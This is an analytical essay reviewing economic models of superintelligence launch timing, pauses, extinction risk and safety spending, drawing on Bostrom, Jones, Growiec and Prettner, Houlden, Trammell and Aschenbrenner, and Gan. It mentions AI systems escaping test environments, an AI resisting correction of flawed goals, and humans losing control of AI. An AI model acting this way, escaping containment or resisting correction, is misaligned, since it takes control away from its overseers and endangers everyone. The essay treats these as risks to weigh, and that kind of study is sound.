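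Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. In Bostrom's example, few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails, even though the average lifespan is the same either way. He represents this caution with *risk aversion* (γ), a number usually applied to money. Here it measures how quickly additional years of life lose value as a person gets more of them. At γ = 0.26, a typical value in health economics, twice as much life is worth only 1.67 times as much, so a person turns down the coin flip.

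| What counts, with a 50% starting risk that falls 10% a year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| The same, with risk aversion of 0.26 | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

The waits don't differ much, which supports Bostrom's claim that his result is fairly robust to these choices. But in every row the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still between 15 and 25 percent. Someone who finds that absurd will probably object to something all four rows have in common, rather than to the discount rate or the value of γ.

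### Who gains from an early launch

The launch date that is best for humanity on average can be bad for most individuals. In the example, without discounting, a person with 10 years left does best if the launch comes after about four months, at a risk of 48 percent. A person with 60 years left does best to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent. A healthy 20-year-old could wait even longer, because they already have the death rate that the launch is meant to bring. After 30 years, the risk would have fallen from 50 percent to about 2 percent, and that person would very probably still be alive.

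Bostrom expects people who are poor or miserable to favor an earlier date too, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Policymakers who follow a *prioritarian* ethic, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore launch sooner. He thinks this holds for poor countries even though their populations are younger, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The age difference only narrows that gap.

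Age makes it harder to say who is worse off. Judging by years left gives the old priority and favors an earlier launch, while judging by years already lived gives the young priority and favors a later one. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim.

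Bostrom gives more attention to the "full cup" view, on which about 70 years make a complete life and further years add little. On this view, the old have almost nothing to gain from launching superintelligence and the young could lose decades, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks the view is plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study suggests that very old people value staying alive, but patients who would give up so little time for good health may be just as unwilling to risk all their remaining time on a launch.

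The argument from priority also requires that the worst off receive the treatments. Bostrom sets aside the question of who would benefit most from superintelligence. If only rich people or rich countries could afford rejuvenation, the poor would face the full risk of extinction but receive little of the gain. No risk is worth taking for someone whose life would become neither longer nor better, so priority for the worse off would then favor delay.

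### Going fast, then pausing

In the models above, safety research proceeds at a constant speed. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He splits the time before launch into two phases, before and after such a system exists. In one of his scenarios, the first phase lasts five years and the risk falls by 5 percent a year. In the second phase, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that.

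If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to about 39 percent by the time the system is ready. The best pause from that point is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk nearly in half, to about 20 percent. After that, safety research becomes so slow that waiting longer does more harm than good. The same 1.3-year pause before the system existed would have removed only about 6 percent of the risk. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

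The first half of that advice is more controversial than the second. When the decision-maker in this scenario can also speed up the first phase, the best plan is to skip that phase entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes five years sooner, but the extinction risk is about 26 percent instead of 20. In the model, saving the people who would die in those five years and bringing better lives forward outweigh the added risk.

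A short pause at the end of development would cause fewer deaths from delay than a halt to training now, because it would last only months or a few years, and each month would improve safety more. Bostrom adds that AI just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, which is another reason not to stay at that stage for long. He also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire.

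However, the sudden improvement in safety research is an assumption, and the rates of 70 and 25 percent are illustrative rather than measured. The advice also assumes that developers can safely keep such a powerful system in the laboratory. If the system could escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's models did before the Hugging Face attack, the risk would begin as soon as the system existed, and a late pause would not prevent it.

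### Would superintelligence end aging?

In all of these models, a successful launch immediately cuts everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom himself gives a reason to doubt this. He doesn't expect AI just short of superintelligence to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might design far better treatments and need fewer trials, but somebody would still have to make them and get them to 8 billion people.

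If treatments arrive 20 years after a successful launch, the best wait in the main example barely changes without discounting, from 9.4 years to 9.5, because postponing the launch still postpones the treatments by the same amount. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait rises from 11.3 years to 18.5. How much life the treatments add matters more than when they arrive. If they add only 20 years, the best wait is 19.5 years even without discounting, and the risk at launch is about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

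Critics in the discussion of the paper also complained that it treats superintelligence as almost the only way to escape death from aging. Medical research might achieve the same thing. Bostrom does consider this possibility. In one calculation, he assumes that the death rate drops to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch. In the five-year scenario above, with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause then rises from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Even before such a drop, he writes, a launch 50 years from now might make sense if people became confident that medicine would soon slow aging by 90 percent.

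He never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap because the answer depends heavily on it. In the discussion, he pointed out that progress on longevity has been slow so far. But existing models may also speed up medical research, and every death they prevent during a halt to training reduces the number of lives lost to the delay.

### Killing some people to save the rest

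In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in his models can also represent the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One commenter argued that this footnote undermines much of the paper. In the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is as good as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Almost everyone would call the certain killing monstrous. Yet the gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, because the certain killing would leave 3 percent of people alive to have children and rebuild.

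Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model to show only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. His later models include other considerations, such as diminishing returns to extra years. He added that a lottery that kills some people and spares others would leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians. He also said that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress.

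The commenter replied that the later models have the same structure with smaller numbers. In the main example, launching at a risk of 18.6 percent is equivalent to killing nearly one person in five so that the others can live for centuries. That seems right, and it is a strong reason not to treat average life expectancy as the only thing that matters, but it doesn't show that every such gamble is wrong. A large vaccination program may kill a few people who would otherwise have lived. Most of us accept that because the risk is tiny and nearly everyone benefits, though hardly anyone would accept a vaccine that killed one person in five.

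The distinction between killing and allowing death doesn't clearly help the case for an early launch. A company that launches a system it believes has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to progress, while the people who die during a delay die of diseases that nobody gave them. Opponents of a pause reply that a government that blocks a cure by force harms the sick, much as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient. That comparison works for a cure that is ready and safe, but stopping the surgeon is much easier to defend if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital.

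These models treat death as the worst possible outcome. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all of humanity, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment than the models imply. Several commenters feared instead that whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to enslave or torture people for a very long time. The models leave out that outcome because they assume people either live well or die, and including it would lengthen the optimal delay.

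### Consent, and people who don't exist yet

A patient who chooses surgery consents to the risk and risks only their own life. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks the launch of a superintelligence should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The lack of consent is the weakest part of the surgery comparison. Consent is also a problem for supporters of a pause, because a dying person who would gladly take the risk hasn't agreed to wait. A vote could decide whose wishes prevail, but some people would still face a danger they had rejected.

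Häggström also argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, though he is probably right that few people would agree to 19 percent. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. That leaves out people who want humanity to continue after they and everyone they know have died.

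Häggström was all the more surprised because much of Bostrom's earlier work is about protecting the distant future. He accuses Bostrom of a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only existing people count. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he said in the discussion that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He compared it to one party in a parliament of moral views, whose position is worth working out separately. That approach is reasonable, but Bostrom also calls one analogy "appropriate" and ends the paper with practical advice, and someone who remembered only those parts would take it for a general case for speed.

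Bostrom pointed out to his critics that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, so a person-affecting view describes real politics better than an impersonal one. This is true, but giving future people less weight doesn't mean giving them none. Few voters would be indifferent to human extinction, even if everyone now alive died happy.

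Giving even a little weight to the future changes the result a lot. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the main example, that means accepting about 819 years instead of 910. The best wait then rises from 9.4 years to 19.6, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 18.6 percent to 6.3 percent. Life expectancy changes slowly around its highest point, so the launch can move by many years before existing people lose much. Bostrom had also planned to analyze timing from the impersonal view, but he left that out to keep the paper from growing even longer. In a 2003 paper, he found that on such a view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

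## How much risk of extinction would faster growth justify?

Bostrom's models trade some years of life against others. Economists have similarly asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for a much richer economy. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. The society must decide how long to run it.

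### When to switch the AI off

The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. Economists estimate this from the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will pay $1,000 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, the value is $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use to assess safety rules. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so $10 million is $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts US consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth about six years of consumption.

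Let *g* be the growth rate while the AI is running, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by *g* in every later year. But with probability δ it destroys all those years, each of which is worth *v*. Society should continue as long as *g* is greater than δ*v*, and stop when

*v* = *g*/δ.

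Calculus gives the same rule. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δ*T*). Let *u*(*c*) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Society should choose the *T* that makes

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

as large as possible. At the best *T* the derivative is zero, so *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) = δ × *u*(*c*), and therefore *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ. The left-hand side is *v*, the utility of a year of life converted into years of consumption.

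With 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 1 percent, *g*/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, *v*, starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion (γ). Jones uses γ in the ordinary way, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value, whereas Bostrom applied it to years of life. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, *v* equals 6 + ln(*c*) when γ is 1, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, and consumption has to rise by only 57 percent.

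| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

At γ = 1, society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Switching it on is justified only if the yearly risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent. Jones made up the risks of 1 and 2 percent to show how sensitive the answer is, and nobody can currently tell whether the real risk is above or below that threshold.

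Faster growth changes the answer much less for cautious people. With growth of 30 percent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the rule allows 80 years of AI at γ = 1, with a 55 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 2 it allows five years, with a chance just under 5 percent, barely more than with 10 percent growth. So someone with a γ of 2 can believe the highest forecasts of AI-driven growth and still refuse to accept much extra risk.

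### Why unlimited wealth is worth little extra

When γ is above 1, money can raise well-being only up to a limit. At γ = 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/*c*. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, twice as much gives 6.5, four times as much gives 6.75, and infinite consumption gives 7. Moving from an ordinary American income to infinite wealth raises utility by only one sixth.

Another model in *The A.I. Dilemma* includes a "singularity" in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. Extinction is now a one-time risk at launch, and without AI the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year. At γ = 2, infinite consumption would add one seventh of the value of the best possible life, so nobody should accept a risk above one seventh, or 14 percent. At the discount rate Jones uses, ordinary growth would eventually provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7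 percent. If AI instead raised growth to 10 percent a year, the limit would be 4.9 percent. Jones said in Stanford GSB's *What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024) that 10 percent growth would be just as good as a singularity, since "we’re all going to be as rich as Bill Gates."

At γ = 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason not to rely on such utility functions to evaluate very large gains.

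The opposite assumption has a problem too, because new products may raise the limit on utility. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that a person with infinite wealth today could live better than one with infinite wealth 1,000 years ago, because today's money buys medicines and machines that did not exist then. If AI raised the limit from 7 to 14, a society with a utility of 6 should accept an extinction risk of more than 50 percent in exchange for infinite wealth. Estimates of γ come from choices among existing goods, so they can't rule this out.

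Jones's rule also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. With 10 percent growth, the poorer person gains from switching on the AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent, and the richer person only at a risk below about 0.8 percent. But people can't take the risk of extinction separately. A poor country that launched the AI would endanger everyone, and a rich country that banned it worldwide would deny the poor a gamble that might be good for them. The argument also holds only if the poor would share in the growth.

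### Longer lives

The results change a great deal if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Jones considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
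|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Additional years of life don't lose value as they accumulate, the way additional money does. With a discount rate of 1 percent and a death rate of 1 percent, future years shrink in value by 2 percent a year, so a person's whole future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 good years now. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67. Someone should therefore accept up to a 25 percent risk of extinction for the lower death rate alone, and the extra consumption raises that limit by only a few percentage points.

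This explains why Bostrom, in whose models people could live 1,400 years, finds such large risks acceptable. For anyone with a γ of 2 or more, higher GDP is a poor reason to risk extinction, and longer life is a much better one. Opponents of a pause who argue mostly from growth are therefore relying on their weaker argument. The argument from longer life is stronger, but it needs evidence that dangerous AI would extend lives, and that safer AI or ordinary medical research would not do so nearly as soon.

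Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces mortality. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction then destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, however, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. Much of that increase is due to population growth: the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. Jones gives another example, without discounting, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. The limit in that example is 50 percent, which is still very high but well below 91 percent.

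### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use similar methods and conclude that society should accept almost no risk. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all valuable work better than people. After such an AI takes over, it grows by up to 40 percent a year. In their main case, growth with AI is 30 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent and γ is 1.5, which they consider realistic. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 0.28 percent. It rises to 45 percent at γ = 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent at γ = 2, where Jones would accept several percent.

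Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about the value of life, not about AI. Jones sets his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as American data suggest. Growiec and Prettner assume that life is worth nothing at a subsistence level of consumption, and they measure today's consumption as a multiple of that level. Their results at all three values of γ fit a multiple of about 47,000. If that represents $47,000 a year, subsistence is one dollar a year. At that multiple, more money can hardly improve people's lives, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption and everything else stayed the same, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent at γ = 1.5 and 8 percent at γ = 2. The figure of 0.28 percent is therefore weak evidence that ordinary caution requires nearly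 perfect safety.

Growiec and Prettner also consider delayed dangers, such as an AI that starts with good goals but resists correction when those goals turn out to be flawed. In their main case, a planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it did so at least 196 years after taking over. The same planner would reject an immediate extinction risk of 0.3 percent, but accepts the delayed one because, at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.3 percent of the value of the future. If the danger keeps growing as people get richer, the planner should never build the AI.

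Another of their calculations holds up better. At γ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the sacrifice is still about 80 percent. An economy growing by 30 percent a year multiplies its consumption by eight in about seven years, so losing seven-eighths of consumption forever leaves people about seven years behind where they would have been. Even people with a γ of 1, who care a lot about getting richer, should therefore accept a delay of roughly seven years to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction.

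The choice of γ, however, is based on how people treat money, which Growiec and Prettner caution may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction. They also point out that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to launch, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks. If so, a launch could go ahead at a level of risk that most people would reject.

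### Adding a pause to the model

In Jones's simplest model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and spreads the danger over the time the AI runs. Ordinary growth gives people less reason to gamble, because they will get richer anyway. In the example with 10 percent growth, a yearly risk of 1 percent and γ just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. At γ = 2, ordinary growth makes the AI worth running only if the discount rate is above 7 percent, whereas Jones's table has it running for four and a half years.

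Houlden then supposes that society can pause for six months before starting an AI that would bring 30 percent growth, and that the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Houlden finds that the pause helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent at best, and in the remaining cases lowers it by around 0.4 percent at worst.

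This seems to undervalue a pause for people who are more risk averse. At γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the AI would add only about 1 percent to the value of the future, so a six-month delay would lose almost nothing. Reducing the yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 percent would more than make up for that loss, and on these assumptions the pause produces a net gain of about 0.2 percent.

Another table in Houlden's post gives the best length for a pause if the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent with each year of waiting. In that table, a pause is worthwhile only if safety improves quickly and either γ or the discount rate is low. In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code behind the table had mistakenly searched for the best option among nearby ones instead of the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the table omits, but the old table is still in the post and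 should not be used as evidence against pausing. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a direct calculation for γ = 2 gives a best pause of about 14 and a half years at a discount rate of 2 percent, and between five and six years at 4 percent.

Houlden warns against taking any of the numbers too literally and notes that a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to make AI safer. As in Bostrom's models, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the risk falls while people wait.

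### Paying to reduce the risk

Society could also develop AI while spending money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with a comparison to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their economic activity to avoid the disease. If a danger of that size justified such a loss, a similar danger from AI might too. Jones admits that the comparison has many limitations, and that 4 percent may not have been the right amount. People were also dying of Covid every day while others decided how to behave, which made the danger much harder to dismiss than a forecast.

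The value of a statistical life leads to a similar conclusion. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this is 5 to 10 percent of income each year, before allowing for how well the spending works.

In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives future generations no weight. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time.

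| Assumption changed | Recommended yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3% |
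| Value of a life $15 million | 20.2% |
| Danger due in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger due in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight for future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks anywhere between zero and 2 percent. The average recommended spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

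These percentages don't fit Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is that the model treats ten years of GDP as one unit of income but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. This makes life look about ten times too valuable relative to the spending. On the stated assumptions, even the first dollar spent on safety buys only about 40 cents' worth of protection, so the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

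This doesn't show that the world spends enough on AI safety. With the same effectiveness, spending is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above about 2.5 percent, and Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent. His assumption about effectiveness is also very pessimistic, because it implies that removing a quarter of the total risk would cost $30 trillion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. In a field this neglected, the first few billion dollars may achieve far more than later ones. If spending 1 percent of US GDP lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, each American would pay $850 for protection worth $10,000. Jones may well be right that society should spend much more than it does, but showing this requires evidence of what safety research can achieve.

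### The break-even reduction in risk

None of this requires concern for people who don't exist yet. Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that governments should base their policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts what citizens would pay to protect themselves. They think a democratic government can't base policy on the vast number of future people, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. They want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, with an allowance for what citizens will pay out of concern for others.

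A pause can take the same test. Suppose it costs 1 percent of one year's GDP, or $850 for each American. At $10 million a life, it pays for itself if it lowers everyone's risk of death by

$850 / $10,000,000 = 0.000085,

or 0.0085 percentage points. That is a reduction of about 1 in 12,000. In a country of 340 million people, it means about 29,000 fewer expected deaths. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone should support such a pause if it removes even one hundredth of that danger.

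But a pause could easily cost more than 1 percent of one year's GDP. By the earlier calculation, a one-year delay costs about $6 trillion over 20 years if AI would raise growth to 3 percent, and $93 trillion if it would raise growth to 10 percent. To make up for these losses, a pause would have to reduce the risk by about 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

Adding up these dollars exaggerates the loss, because a dollar matters less to people who are already getting much richer. Jones's utility function corrects for this. The table shows the reduction in extinction risk that would make up for a one-year delay, calculated with that function, his discount and death rates, and a starting risk of 1 percent.

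| Risk aversion (γ) | AI would raise growth to 3% | AI would raise growth to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 points | 0.72 points |
| 2 | 0.06 points | 0.19 points |
| 3 | 0.04 points | 0.11 points |

These thresholds are far above 0.0085 points but still below 1 point. They leave out medical progress. If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold for 10 percent growth at γ = 2 would rise from 0.19 points to 0.64, close to the 0.75 points we get by just counting the people who die during a year's delay. Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.1 percent could reasonably reject the pause in most of these cases, because even eliminating that risk would not justify the delay.

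The calculation also omits other considerations that favor a pause. It gives no weight to future generations, and it counts only American lives even though a pause in the United States might protect people everywhere. Economists also estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, using evidence such as the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs. People who accept those risks expect their children and their country to live on if they die. Nobody has comparable evidence of what people would pay to avoid a risk of everyone dying together, but many would surely pay more than they would to avoid the same risk to themselves alone.

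The comparison also assumes that a pause is the cheapest way to reduce the risk. If spending $850 a person on safety research would reduce it more than a pause would, governments should fund the research first. And a low threshold doesn't justify a pause that leaves the risk unchanged or increases it.

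## Would a pause lower the risk?

A pause might only postpone a catastrophe. Suppose that launching an advanced AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and that the chance is still 5 percent after a one-year pause. The pause gives people an extra year of life if the AI would have killed them, so the expected gain is 5 percent of a year, or about 18 days per person. But the reduction in the probability of catastrophe (Δp) is zero, and 18 days is a small gain compared with a year of lost growth and medical progress.

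### Danger from standing still and danger from moving on

*State risk* is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear weapons are an example, since a nuclear war could start in any year that countries keep them. *Transition risk* comes from each step to a more advanced technology, however long the step takes. A laboratory that trains a model with unknown abilities takes that risk once, whether the training lasts a month or a year.

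Suppose AI has ten more levels to pass through. Each year at a level carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and each step up carries 2 percent. If every level lasts a year, the total risk is about 26 percent. If every level lasts two years and nobody learns anything in the extra time, the total rises to 33 percent, because the risk from time spent at each level doubles while the risk from each step stays the same. If people use the extra time to halve the risk of each step, the total falls back to 26 percent, the same as without the delay. If they also halve the yearly risk at each level, it drops to 18 percent.

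### Why faster progress might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their simplest model, all risk is state risk, and the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. The time spent at each level is one divided by the speed of progress there, written *Ȧ*, so the total risk is

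*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*Ȧ* d*A*,

and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−*X*). If the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year and the world needs 50 more years of progress to reach safety, the chance of survival is 90.5 percent. At twice the speed the world needs 25 years, and the chance is 95.1 percent. Faster progress may raise the yearly danger for a while, because dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but the world also gets past them sooner.

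The argument holds only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, however fast technology advances. Stopping wouldn't prevent one either. If technology were frozen at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving for 5,000.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other mechanism, as in Jones's models, a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. Even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last, the hazard rate can rise at first and then fall as spending on safety catches up. The prospect of a richer future also makes safety more valuable today, so expected growth can lower the risk before it arrives.

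The wealth mechanism works only if governments respond sensibly to danger. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries may pay for dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The mechanism may also be too slow. If AI goes from automating its own development to surpassing every human expert in 18 months, as some forecasters expect, people will have little time to get richer and vote for more safety before the most dangerous step.

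### When speed adds risk

The results above assume that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which they don't, where the danger grows with technology but safeguards improve over time at a pace that technology doesn't affect. The hazard rate after *t* years is *A* × (1 + *t*)^(−2), where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk *X* is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

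This example is closer to what supporters of a pause have in mind. They want to hold back AI capabilities while safety research continues, which changes the order in which technologies arrive. A general argument for progress has little bearing on that kind of pause, though it does count against one that also stops safety research or lasts forever.

Whether a pause lowers transition risk depends on how the danger responds to speed. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to *Ȧ*^ζ, where *Ȧ* is the speed of technological progress. The total risk of a given step is then proportional to *Ȧ*^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no direct difference, because a faster step is more dangerous per month but takes fewer months. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. An exponent above 1 seems plausible for AI if developers who train several new systems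 at once can't apply what they learn from one to the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a strong enough policy response could still make faster growth safer.

In a newer version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high." They are writing about technology in general, though, and frontier AI could be advancing faster than its own safest rate even if the rest of technology is advancing too slowly.

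### A cap on risk and a limit on delay

If safety research continues during a pause, the pause's value depends on *safety productivity*, meaning how much a month of that research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines what a regulator could promise without knowing safety productivity.

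Gan's scenario begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The monthly hazard is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state risk of the current model, *k* is the transition risk of each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both kinds of risk contribute equally at full speed. A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

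The regulator promises to cap the hazard at about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if every chip is used for safety research, which makes about 17 months in all. The laboratories have 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

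His strict rule works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. Laboratories freeze capabilities for the first year and devote all computing power to safety research. They then carry out the development they would have done at full speed, one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so this takes an eighth of their chips instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure is based on more productive safety research than the 8 percent figure, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit. If research were only three-quarters as productive as assumed, the risk at full speed would be about 86 percent.

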